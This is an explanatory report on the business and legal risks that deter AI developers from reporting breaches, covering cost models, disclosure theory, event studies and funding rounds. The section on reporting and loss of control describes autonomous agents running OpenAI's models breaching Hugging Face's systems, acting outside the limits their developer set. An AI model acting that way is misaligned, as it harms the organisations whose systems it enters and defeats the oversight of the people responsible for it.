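# Business and legal risks that deter AI companies from reporting breaches

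## What it means for an AI company to report a breach

A breach, or intrusion, is unauthorized access to a company's systems, data or models. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold customer data, unpublished research and model weights that an intruder might want. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Reporting a breach means telling a government body, whether or not the public ever learns of it. US law often lets the company choose whether to report, and it may decide against reporting for fear of losing investors or customers, or of lawsuits and regulators.

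OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this decision in 2023. Early that year, a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024, relying mainly on two anonymous sources familiar with the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the article as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

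According to those two people, executives told employees at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also informed the board of directors. They did not tell the public, the FBI or anyone else in law enforcement. They kept the news from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also judged that national security was not at stake, because they believed the hacker was acting alone and knew of no links to a foreign state. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, confirmed part of this account to the Times when she referred to an incident that the company had "addressed and shared with our board". The account of the executives' reasoning rests only on the anonymous sources.

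The belief about the hacker is the weaker of the two reasons. A company can usually work out which accounts an intruder used and what they copied, but it is much harder to tell from inside its own network who the intruder was and who they worked for. The FBI and the intelligence agencies can compare an intruder's tools and servers with those from other cases. OpenAI's executives may have had good evidence and may have been right, but they decided the government did not need to know before consulting the agencies best placed to check.

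Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had thought its security "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He also said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo with board members and cited the memo when it fired him in 2024. Bourgeois, speaking for OpenAI, said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his account of its security, including this incident. The reason OpenAI gave for firing him was leaking. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) repeats a report that the alleged leak was to journalists, but Aschenbrenner says it was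 a brainstorming document he had sent three outside researchers for comment.

The dates in these accounts conflict. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wrote the memo as an OpenAI employee, that a "major security incident" followed a few weeks later, and that he then sent the memo to board members. OpenAI says it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined. Both statements can be true only if they concern different incidents. The Times took his podcast remarks as an allusion to the early 2023 breach, while a footnote to Patel's transcript says only that an item once linked there was not the incident he meant. OpenAI may have had a second intrusion that it never made public, or someone may have the dates wrong.

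The importance of the stolen material was also debatable. Daniela Amodei, president of rival Anthropic, told the Times in 2024 that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. She was talking about the models of 2024, which were far less capable than those of 2026.

### Reporting, public disclosure and loss of control

Public disclosure means telling customers, investors or the public about a breach. A company can do that without telling any government body, or it can tell only the FBI. OpenAI did neither in 2023. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, did both after an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the repairs, advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. The public notice helped users protect their accounts, which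 a confidential report could not have done, while the report to law enforcement reached people with the power to look for the intruder.

Many reports are voluntary. No general US law requires a company to tell the FBI that it has been hacked, but particular statutes and rules require it to notify some authority in certain cases, such as when personal data has leaked. A voluntary report can be a phone call in which the company decides how much to share. A required report typically has a deadline, a list of facts to supply, and penalties for failing to comply. Even then, the company is usually the first to judge whether the facts meet the legal test, so a duty to report narrows its choice but doesn't entirely remove it.

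When Hugging Face published its notice of the intrusion on July 16, it knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack but not who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said that the agent's sophistication had led the company to suspect a frontier developer, the German broadcaster DW reported. Five days after the notice, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

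Hugging Face was breached by an outsider, but for OpenAI the same event was a loss-of-control incident, meaning one in which a company's own AI agents act outside the limits set for them. A company that reports an outsider's breach goes to the authorities as the victim of a crime, while one that reports what its own agents did may be describing harm to somebody else, and so has more reason to speak through its lawyers. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but his company, Hugging Face, had already gone to law enforcement, and The Record found it unclear whether it would withdraw the complaint.

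In the first days after detecting an incident, a company may not know which kind it is. An intruder with stolen credentials could direct the company's agents, and the resulting logs might look much like those of agents that had misbehaved on their own.

### Who can receive a report

The FBI investigates computer crime and economic espionage. Once a company reports a breach, the FBI can examine the traces the intruder left, ask prosecutors to obtain subpoenas and search warrants, seize servers, and work with police forces abroad. Federal prosecutors can then bring charges. The FBI can also warn other possible targets of the same intruder. It cannot fine the victim for weak security, so reporting to it is less threatening than reporting to a regulator.

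The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security that does defensive work and does not prosecute anyone. It can advise a company on shutting out an intruder and use the technical details to alert others, usually without naming the victim. CISA is the natural agency to contact first for a company that mainly wants help or wants to help others, although a large AI developer may already employ or hire people with the same skills.

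Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency collect information abroad that private security firms cannot get, and may be able to tell whether a foreign government directed an intrusion or has obtained what the intruder took. OpenAI's executives answered this question for themselves in 2023. But much of what an agency learns is classified, so it may be unable to share the answer with a company that gave it information about a breach.

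State attorneys general enforce state laws on breach notification and consumer protection, so the office that receives a company's report may also sue the company. It can demand documents and seek penalties, and some states post the breach notices they receive on public websites. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, companies report certain serious safety incidents to a different agency, the state's Office of Emergency Services.

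The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale and trading of shares. It requires listed companies to report a breach that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company reports the breach in a public filing, so reporting it to the SEC also discloses it to the public. The SEC can investigate whether the company misled investors, bring civil cases, and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Its rules against fraud also apply to private companies that sell shares to investors.

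A company that reports a breach can get help from the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies, which have little power to punish it for poor security. State attorneys general and the SEC do have that power, and they offer little help with an intruder. Legal risk would deter companies much less if they could be sure that a report to the first group would never reach the second.

### Why a confidential report still creates exposure

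An AI company that reports a breach to the federal government cannot be sure that the details will stay confidential. Federal agencies routinely share information about cyber threats with one another. If the FBI finds a suspect, prosecutors may describe the intrusion in an indictment, and witnesses may describe it again at trial. Congress can ask an agency what it knows. Journalists and litigants can file public-records requests, and although exemptions protect trade secrets and many investigative files, the agency and the courts, rather than the company, decide whether those exemptions apply.

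A report also creates a dated record of what the company knew. Suppose a company reports an intrusion to the FBI on March 10, then assures a large customer in April that it knows of no serious security problem. If the customer sues a year later, the March 10 report is strong evidence that the company knew otherwise. Without it, the customer's lawyers would have to work out from internal documents who knew what, and when.

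Reporting early carries a further risk because early findings are often wrong. A company might write in the first week that the intruder did not reach its model weights, then find in the second month that it was mistaken. An honest error can then look like concealment. Lawyers therefore have a reason to advise waiting, even though investigators can make the most use of what the company knows in the first days.

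Still, the report itself creates less of this exposure than it may seem. A company that stays silent still has records of the breach. OpenAI's executives told employees at an all-hands meeting and informed the board, and Aschenbrenner put his worries in writing. The story was in the newspapers about fifteen months after the meeting, even though OpenAI had not reported the breach to the FBI. A report adds a copy held by someone the company does not control, with a date the company cannot later dispute.

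A company might also fear that reported breaches would strengthen the case for government control of AI development. This fear has had more basis since June 2026, when President Trump, according to DW, ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems before their public release.

### Which developers are private and which are listed

Whether an AI developer is publicly listed affects whom it must tell about a breach and who may punish it for the news. A private company answers to a limited number of investors and can speak to them confidentially. A listed company has public shareholders and a share price that can fall within minutes of an announcement, and it must follow the SEC's disclosure rules. OpenAI was private at the time of the 2023 intrusion, so it had no duty to inform the stock market.

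Two developers have crossed that line in 2026. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in the year, priced its initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) at $135 a share on June 11 and raised $75 billion, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). People who invest in xAI's models through SpaceX are also investing in rockets and satellites, so a breach at xAI would have to be serious to matter much to SpaceX's overall value.

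Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has no such cushion. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, with trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever. The shares opened 34% above the offer price but had lost more than half of that gain by mid-afternoon. If the stock can move that much in a day on no particular news, it could also move a long way on news of stolen model weights.

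Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all develop large AI models and have been publicly traded for years. As with SpaceX, their other businesses are so large that an intrusion confined to the AI side may matter less to shareholders.

OpenAI remains private as of early December 2026, but it has filed confidentially for an offering, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026), which put its value at $852 billion. Forlini (2026) reported on December 4, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, that the company now plans to list in 2027. Forlini also cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting both the amount and the valuation it sought. If OpenAI discovered an intruder this month, it would have to decide whom to tell while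 raising money from private investors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

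## How a company weighs reporting against silence

A company deciding whether to report a breach can compare what each choice is likely to cost. An expected cost is a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 20% chance of losing $100 million counts as $20 million. The comparison needs six quantities:

- L is the loss the company suffers if the breach becomes publicly known, through lost customers, a lower valuation or lawsuits.
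- q is the chance that the breach becomes known if the company reports it.
- K is the cost of handling the report, mostly the time of lawyers and engineers.
- B is the value to the company of any help the government gives it.
- p is the chance that the breach becomes known even though the company hid it.
- M is the added penalty for concealment, such as a fine or the anger of customers who feel deceived.

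Reporting is cheaper than silence when

qL + K − B < p(L + M)

A company weighs the expected cost of reporting against the expected cost of silence. Neither cost includes the damage the intruder has already done, because the company bears that damage whether or not it reports.

In an invented example, L is $500 million, M is $300 million, K is $10 million and B is $20 million, and the company estimates q at 0.5 and p at 0.2. Reporting then costs 0.5 × 500 + 10 − 20, or $240 million. Silence costs 0.2 × (500 + 300), or $160 million, so the company saves $80 million on average by keeping quiet. Each later row of the table changes only one of these figures.

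| Invented case | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $240m | $160m | Silence |
| p rises to 0.3 | $240m | $240m | Equal |
| p rises to 0.4 | $240m | $320m | Reporting |
| q falls to 0.2 | $90m | $160m | Reporting |
| M rises to $700m | $240m | $240m | Equal |
| B rises to $100m | $160m | $160m | Equal |
| L rises to $5 billion | $2,490m | $1,060m | Silence |

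In the starting case, reporting raises the chance of publicity from 20% (p) to 50% (q), which adds $150 million to the company's expected losses. In return, the company gets help worth $10 million more than the cost of handling the report, and it avoids a 20% chance of a $300 million penalty, which is worth $60 million. Silence is therefore less expensive by $80 million. Reporting becomes the less expensive choice if p exceeds 0.3 or if q falls to 0.2. To change the result on its own, the penalty for concealment would have to more than double, or government help would have to be worth over five times as much.

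Reporting becomes less attractive to a company as the breach gets bigger. If L is $5 billion, silence is cheaper than reporting by more than $1.4 billion, because a $300 million penalty is small next to the loss. A fixed fine therefore does least to encourage companies to report the breaches that would hurt them most, which are probably the ones the government most wants to hear about.

Executives have to guess at p and q. The chance that a hidden breach surfaces grows with time. At 10% a year, it reaches 34% over four years, above the 0.3 threshold. An executive who looks only twelve months ahead would estimate 10% and stay silent. The chance also grows with the number of people who know about the breach, and in OpenAI's 2023 case, that included its staff.

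As for q, a confidential report can leak through the organization that receives it. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from early 2003 involving CERT, a government-sponsored center that collects reports of internet security problems. In one, the security firm Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, claiming that the center had passed details of software flaws to third parties. In the other, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. Both cases involved reports of software flaws, but a company that reports a breach runs the same kind of risk.

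The help a company can expect is also uncertain. Companies that notify law enforcement hope to see the culprits face justice and to recover some of their losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. Recovery may be worth a good deal when an intruder has stolen money, but it is worth much less when the intruder has copied model weights or research, because an arrest doesn't erase the copies.

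### When outsiders treat silence as bad news

The inequality assumes that a company loses nothing by staying silent unless the breach surfaces. Two economists argued in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers should punish silence itself. Their theory concerns public disclosure, but it also applies to government reports, because a company has less to lose when a report becomes public if customers and investors already assume the worst about silent companies.

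In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing about the contents but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the box must hold exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller with any apples therefore does best to reveal the true number.

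In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot falsify it. The buyer assumes that any missing data is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. If breaches worked like this, every company with a clean record would say so, customers would conclude that the silent companies had suffered breaches, and a company would gain nothing by hiding one.

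Breaches rarely meet the conditions in Grossman's and Milgrom's models of disclosure. Grossman assumes that sellers can make statements, and buyers can later check them, at negligible cost. He also assumes that buyers know the seller knows what he is selling. Milgrom's model requires costless communication and a buyer who can detect that the seller is withholding something. A software company's customers usually cannot tell whether there is a breach to disclose, and neither can the company if it has not noticed the intruder.

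*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One relies on investors not knowing whether the manager has any news. Suppose that 100 companies would each be worth $100 million without a breach, and that ten of them have had a severe one that would cut their value to $60 million if investors knew. Investors know that ten companies were breached but not which ten. If all 100 stay silent, investors value each at the average, so a company that hides a breach is valued at $96 million instead of $60 million.

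Suppose that ten of 100 companies have had severe breaches and are worth $60 million each, while the other 90 have had none and are worth $100 million each. If all of them stay silent, investors can't tell them apart and value each at the average of $96 million. Silence adds $36 million to the value of each breached company and takes $4 million off each of the others, which can't prove that they are hiding nothing. A company with a minor breach that lowers its value by just $1 million does better to disclose it, because investors would then value the company at $99 million instead of $96 million. Outsiders could end up hearing about the minor breaches and not the severe ones.

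News of a breach often changes future earnings, because customers may leave when they hear it. In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analyzed disclosure that is costly in this way. In his model, managers disclose only if the rise in the share price outweighs the cost, so a silent company may have middling news rather than terrible news. The cost of proof can also keep companies silent. Suppose an outside audit costing $5 million could prove one of the 90 companies clean. While the others stay silent, the proof would add only $4 million to the company's value, so it would not buy the audit. If most of the clean companies did buy one, investors would again treat silence as a strong sign of a breach, and the remaining clean companies would have to buy audits too.

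A direct question from a large customer can restore some of the pressure to disclose that Grossman describes. A company that knows of no breach can truthfully say so, which makes a refusal to answer look suspicious, and a false answer may be fraud. But the value of an honest "we know of nothing" depends on how well the company can detect intruders.

### What other firms gain from a report

In the inequality, B counts only the help that the reporting company receives. A report may also let the government warn other firms about the same intruder, and those firms pay nothing for the warning. Suppose the warning would save them $150 million in the first invented example. Reporting costs the company $80 million more than silence, so it would still save money by staying silent, even though all the firms together, including the company, would be $70 million better off if it reported.

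Firms can also warn one another directly, without going through the government. Since 1998 the US government has encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers for this purpose. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows that firms may withhold information even when sharing it costs nothing and carries no risk of a leak. In the paper's model, two firms each decide how much to spend on security. Spending lowers a firm's own chance of a breach, with diminishing returns, and it also lowers the other firm's chance if the first shares what it learns. Each firm's loss from a breach is fixed, so neither gains when the other is breached.

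In one of their numerical examples, the first firm would spend 10 on security and the second 8 if each were alone. If an outside body makes the first share a quarter of its security information and the second share half, the first can cut its spending to just under 7 and the second to just over 6, and both remain as safe as before.

But the first firm can save more by breaking the agreement. If it stops sharing, the second firm must go back to spending 8. Half the benefit of that spending still reaches the first firm, so the first firm can stay equally safe by spending only 6. The second firm gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that firms left to choose will share nothing, because when a firm shares, its partner can spend less, and the firm then has less to learn from its partner.

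Enforced sharing always lowers the firms' total costs in this model, but it does not always make them safer. Depending on how security spending affects risk, a firm may cut that spending so far that breaches become slightly more likely. Gordon and colleagues also describe how firms could be made to share willingly if the sharing body charged each member for the losses that the others suffer and paid it a fixed subsidy. To set the right amounts, the body would need to know each member's potential losses and how spending changes that member's risk, which would be difficult to find out.

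The model fits a standing arrangement between similar firms better than a single report to the FBI. A company that reports one intrusion has little reason to fear that its rivals will cut their security budgets as a result. Its simpler problem is that other firms may benefit from the report without paying for it.

Gal-Or and Ghose add competition for customers and the risk of leaks. In their model, two rivals choose how much to spend on security and how much to share through an industry alliance, then set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk that news of its breaches will leak and drive customers away, some to the rival. This risk corresponds to qL in the inequality. Sharing also helps, because customers have more confidence in a firm that can learn from its competitor's experience.

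When a firm shares information, the direct benefit goes to the rival that receives it. The sharing firm gains only indirectly, because stronger demand leads the rival to raise its price, which lets the sharing firm charge more too. At low levels of sharing, this gain exceeds the cost of possible leaks, so both firms share some information but never all of it. They share more when their products are close substitutes, because they then have more to gain from softer price competition. Larger firms also share more, since they earn the higher price on more sales. If sharing doesn't raise demand, neither firm shares any information.

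Even when two firms share security information, they share less than would maximize their combined profits, because neither counts what the other gains. The best level of sharing for society is higher still, because customers benefit too. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favor letting firms coordinate on security, as long as they do not use the arrangement to fix prices.

In this model, sharing benefits a company because it gives customers confidence. A confidential report to the FBI can't do that because customers never hear of it, so the company has only the FBI's help to weigh against the risk of a leak. The finding about competition may also not apply to frontier AI developers, which compete on the capability of their models as well as on price. A developer that helps a rival protect its research may get nothing in return.

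### When the law requires a report

A government that expects too few voluntary reports can make them compulsory. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modeled such a law while the European Union was negotiating one. In their model, two identical firms choose how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches they detect. A breach at one firm can spread to the other. The authority uses each report to advise the other firm, which makes a breach less likely to spread. The reporting firm gains nothing from its own report.

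Reporting carries a disclosure cost, which covers paperwork and any harm from publicity. A firm that does not report may face a security audit, and the audit always finds the breach. The firm then pays the disclosure cost anyway, plus a fine. It therefore reports only if the chance of an audit is at least

L / (L + M)

where L is the disclosure cost and M the fine. This is the earlier inequality with p as the chance of an audit, K and B set to zero, and q set to 1, because a firm that reports always bears the disclosure cost. With L at $500 million and M at $300 million, the chance of an audit would have to reach 62.5%. In the first invented example a p of 30% was enough, mainly because the report had only an even chance of becoming public. Keeping reports confidential can thus take the place of a great many audits.

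In this model, only audits can expose a hidden breach, so without them no fine is large enough to make firms report. Employees, journalists and the hackers themselves also expose real breaches, so a firm that stays silent risks discovery even without audits. The model therefore probably overstates how many audits a government would need.

The number of audits needed could still be very large. Laube and Böhme use the example of Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012. If the fine equals the disclosure cost, the chance of an audit has to be 50%, which means about 40,000 audits in whatever period the law sets. A law that covered only frontier AI developers would avoid this problem, since a regulator could inspect all of them.

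Higher fines would allow fewer audits, but an auditor in the model cannot tell a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both would pay the same fine. Regulators have the same difficulty as Dye's investors, who cannot tell whether a silent manager has any news. Laube and Böhme assume that firms miss 20% of breaches and call that optimistic, citing a 1999 test in which the best detection systems caught about 80% of attacks.

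The threat of fines also affects how firms spend their security budgets. In a companion model, Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), firms under a reporting duty spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, because they may be punished if an audit finds a breach they missed. A law that punished only deliberate concealment would spare firms that made an honest mistake, but it would also give firms a reason not to look too hard for intruders, since they can't conceal a breach they don't know about.

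In Laube and Böhme's analysis, compulsory reporting is more worthwhile when breaches spread easily between firms, the authority turns reports into useful advice, disclosure is cheap, and firms detect most of their breaches. Where breaches seldom spread and disclosure is expensive, even a planner who controlled both firms in the model and cared only about their total costs would choose not to report. Laube and Böhme found no empirical evidence on how useful the authorities' advice is to other firms, and they considered such reporting laws questionable without it.

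## Investor confidence, funding rounds and company value

Investors bear much of the loss when a breach becomes public. They have paid for a share of a company's future profits, so they value it less if the news lowers the profits they expect or makes them less confident in the forecast. One common formula values a company by dividing next year's expected cash earnings by the difference between the annual return investors require and the annual growth rate of those earnings. Suppose an AI developer is expected to earn $5 billion next year, its earnings are expected to grow by 5% a year after that, and its investors require a 10% return. The company is worth $5 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $100 billion. Each row of the table makes one change to this example.

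| What investors conclude from the breach | Change in the formula | Company value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company faces a one-time bill | $500 million, paid once | $99.5bn | 0.5% |
| Some customers will leave for good | Earnings 2% lower every year | $98bn | 2% |
| The managers are less reliable than they seemed | Required return rises to 10.25% | $95.2bn | 4.8% |
| Rivals can now match its models | Growth falls to 4.5% | $90.9bn | 9.1% |

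Here, a half-point cut in growth reduces a company's value the most, and the bill for lawyers and engineers reduces it the least. Investors value frontier developers mainly for their growth. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The company also lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it through a one-off charge, so its shareholders are paying for profits they expect later.

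A breach may suggest that managers were careless and, if they were slow to admit it, that they hide bad news. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, argues that a fall in the share price after an incident may partly reflect lower trust in management and its disclosures. Shareholders who lose trust in a board can normally try to vote it out, but Anthropic's public shareholders have little power to do so, and their main option is to sell. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust can choose most of the directors.

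The last row of the table applies to companies whose main asset a thief can copy. Stolen weights spare a rival the cost of training a model, but stolen training methods may do more lasting damage because the rival can use them in future models. Anthropic delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

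Investors may still think a theft would cost the company less than this suggests. *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis by the investment-data firm PitchBook, attributes the company's advantage more to Claude Code, a programming tool that business customers have built into their own systems, than to its benchmark scores. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to 12 months. By that estimate, between a quarter and a half of the lead that stolen weights represent would remain after a year, while customers would still find it expensive to switch. The argument is weaker for stolen research on unreleased models, because the company has not yet benefited from the lead it would provide.

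### What event studies find

For listed companies, researchers can measure investors' response to a breach with an event study. They use a share's past returns to estimate what it would have returned without the news, then subtract that estimate from the actual return to get the abnormal return. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day a breach becomes public and the share falls 3%, the expected return is −1.2% and the abnormal return is −1.8%. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news.

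*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 167 cyber incidents at 73 North American firms between 2012 and 2022, found by filtering more than 100,000 news headlines. The average abnormal return over three days was between −0.74% and −0.89%, depending on the calculation, which is close to the −0.77% in an earlier study it cites, by Kamiya and colleagues.

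Celeny and colleagues then corrected for two problems that earlier studies of cyberattacks had often ignored. Share prices can swing more widely around news of an attack, and attacked firms tend to resemble one another, so their prices move together. Both problems make an average look more certain than it is. After the corrections, the researchers could not distinguish the average fall from chance. The fall may still be real, because their figures imply that individual results had a standard deviation of roughly five percentage points, which would easily obscure a typical fall of less than 1%.

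Data breaches were the only type of incident with a statistically significant effect on share prices. They lowered prices by about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion on average, but the median loss was only $105 million, so a few very large companies account for much of the average. Healthcare firms had the largest estimated fall of any sector, at 5.2%, and consumer-products firms had an estimated gain of 1.6%, but neither figure was statistically significant in the main results.

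Other studies disagree by much more than this. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) cites an early study that found a 4.7% fall over three days and a later one that found losses of 15% to 18% over the following year. It also cites studies that found no significant effect and some that found gains, possibly because investors welcomed the security spending that companies announced after a breach.

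The findings conflict partly because the researchers include different companies and incidents. Celeny and colleagues left out firms worth less than $300 million. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied companies that reported a material incident under Item 1.05, a heading the SEC created for such reports in 2023. Share prices fell on average, and Block found larger falls at smaller companies, some of which the $300 million cutoff would exclude. Item 1.05 filings also cover only some of the incidents that companies disclose. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) identified 309 company filings about cyber incidents, of which only 48 used Item 1.05. Even after Item 1.05 took effect, companies reported about two thirds of the incidents under other headings.

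Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found that stock markets reacted more negatively to news of cyberattacks on firms that society expects to protect private data. AI developers whose chatbots hold users' personal conversations probably belong in this group.

Researchers also measure share performance over different periods. ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate examined companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, from 2022 through 2024. Those that reported significant incidents underperformed the market by nearly 5% on average, and the gap grew over time, according to *Cyber Incidents* (2026). A longer period gives investors time to learn what a breach cost, but it also gives unrelated bad news more time to affect share prices. A badly run company may have both weak security and poor sales, so a fall in its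 share price caused by poor sales could be blamed on the breach. ISS sells cyber-risk scores, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

Investors may price in some of the damage before a breach occurs. Maréchal and Monnet, in *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, scored more than 7,000 listed firms on how closely their annual reports matched descriptions of known cyberattacks. Shares of high-scoring firms earned higher returns, as one would expect if investors demanded compensation for the risk. If so, the prices of these shares already reflect some chance of a breach and should fall less when one happens. But the score measures what firms write about cyber risk, which may differ from how exposed they are.

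Mutallimov and colleagues used company accounts to compare 338 attacked firms with firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries, over the four quarters before and after each incident became public. The attacked firms' spending and liabilities rose and their earnings fell. After data breaches, firms took on liabilities to pay for repairs and better systems, while ransomware mostly disrupted operations and reduced earnings. The costs therefore seem to be real and to last for months, even if the share price barely moves in the first three days.

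All these studies leave out breaches that never became public. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, an event study also measures the cost investors expect, which may differ from what the company ends up paying. Averages from announced breaches are a poor guide to L for a breach the company has hidden, because share prices have fallen further when an attack the company had withheld came to light.

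### How a breach affects a private funding round

A private company has no daily share price, so a breach instead affects the terms on which it can raise money. Suppose a developer agrees on March 1 to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $800 billion before the new money, which would give the new investors 2.44% of the company. At this stage, the agreement is a term sheet, most of which is not binding.

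In March, the investors carry out due diligence, which means checking the company before they commit. Their lawyers send a list of questions, often including one about past security incidents, and the investors may ask to see security test results. The company usually answers under a confidentiality agreement, but telling more people about a breach still raises the risk of a leak.

On April 1, the two sides sign a stock purchase agreement. Many US startups begin with the National Venture Capital Association's model version, in which the company makes representations and warranties. These are statements of fact that expose the company to claims if they are false. The company lists any exceptions in an attached disclosure schedule, which should include any known breach that would make one of the statements untrue.

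Whether a company's statements in an investment agreement would reveal a breach depends on their wording. A statement that nobody has gained access to personal data would be true even if an intruder had copied research, as one did at OpenAI in 2023. Investors in an AI developer therefore have reason to ask for a statement that also covers weights and trade secrets. Agreements often include a broader assurance that the company has not left out any material fact whose omission would make its other statements misleading.

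The money is due on May 1, at the closing. A typical closing condition is that the company's statements are still true that day, and an officer signs a certificate confirming this. If the company discovers an intruder on April 10, it may have to choose between telling the investors and signing a false certificate. If it tells them, the investors can accept the news, refuse to close or demand a lower price. At a valuation of $720 billion, the same $20 billion would buy 2.70% of the company. If the new price per share is lower than in an earlier round, the earlier investors may also have a contractual right to extra shares, which would further dilute founders and employees. The new investors could instead keep the price and hold back part of the money until the company has fixed its security.

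The outcome could be very different if the company discovers the same intruder on May 2. Representations that cover only what the company knows would have been true at the closing, but those without that limit would have been false if the intruder was already inside. Managers who suspect a problem in late April therefore have a reason to wait until the money arrives before investigating or calling the FBI.

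A company can receive its money much sooner after setting the price in an initial public offering than in a private round. Anthropic expected to close its offering two days after setting the price. Private rounds can take weeks or months, and large ones sometimes close in stages, with the company confirming its statements to investors each time. The longer a round stays open, the more likely the company is to discover a breach before it receives the money. OpenAI faces this risk with its unfinished $20 billion round.

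A breach can also complicate employee share sales. In a tender offer, the company or outside investors offer to buy employees' shares at a fixed price, and the offer usually stays open for several weeks. The sellers may know about a breach when outside buyers do not, and selling shares while hiding important information from the buyer may be fraud. If the company learns of a serious breach while the offer is open, it may have to update the information it gave buyers, extend the deadline or withdraw the offer.

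OpenAI sold shares around the time of its 2023 breach. Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023, and late that month TechCrunch reported that venture capital firms had bought more than $300 million of the company's shares at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told those buyers about the breach.

Private companies rarely publish the terms on which they raise money, so researchers cannot study funding rounds the way they study share prices. Research on borrowing offers indirect evidence. Kamiya and colleagues, whose work Celeny and colleagues review, found that attacked firms' credit ratings fell, and ratings affect what lenders charge. Another study in that review found that when news coverage of cyberattacks in a US county rose by 1%, new municipal bonds there paid 0.037 to 0.059 percentage points more in interest. A third found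 no effect on municipal bond yields in the first 30 days after an attack, then a gradual fall over two years as local governments spent more on technology. Lenders seem to take attacks into account, and they may charge less when borrowers respond by spending more on technology. Venture investors take more risk than bondholders and can negotiate directly with a company, so they might respond differently.

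### Yahoo's sale to Verizon

Yahoo is the best-known case of a breach changing the price of a deal. In late 2014, hackers working with Russian intelligence officers stole data on hundreds of millions of Yahoo accounts. Within days, the company's security team knew that the hackers had taken usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and scrambled passwords. Senior managers and lawyers also learned of the theft. Yahoo consulted law enforcement and warned 26 users the hackers had targeted, but it did not tell its shareholders or the other users for almost two years.

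In July 2016, Verizon agreed to buy Yahoo's main internet business for $4.83 billion. In the purchase agreement, Yahoo stated that it knew of no significant security breaches. In September, Yahoo told Verizon about a 2014 data theft, shortly before announcing publicly that hackers had taken data from at least 500 million accounts. Yahoo's share price fell by 3%, cutting its market value by about $1.3 billion. Verizon's general counsel said in October that the breach might be serious enough to let Verizon withdraw from the deal.

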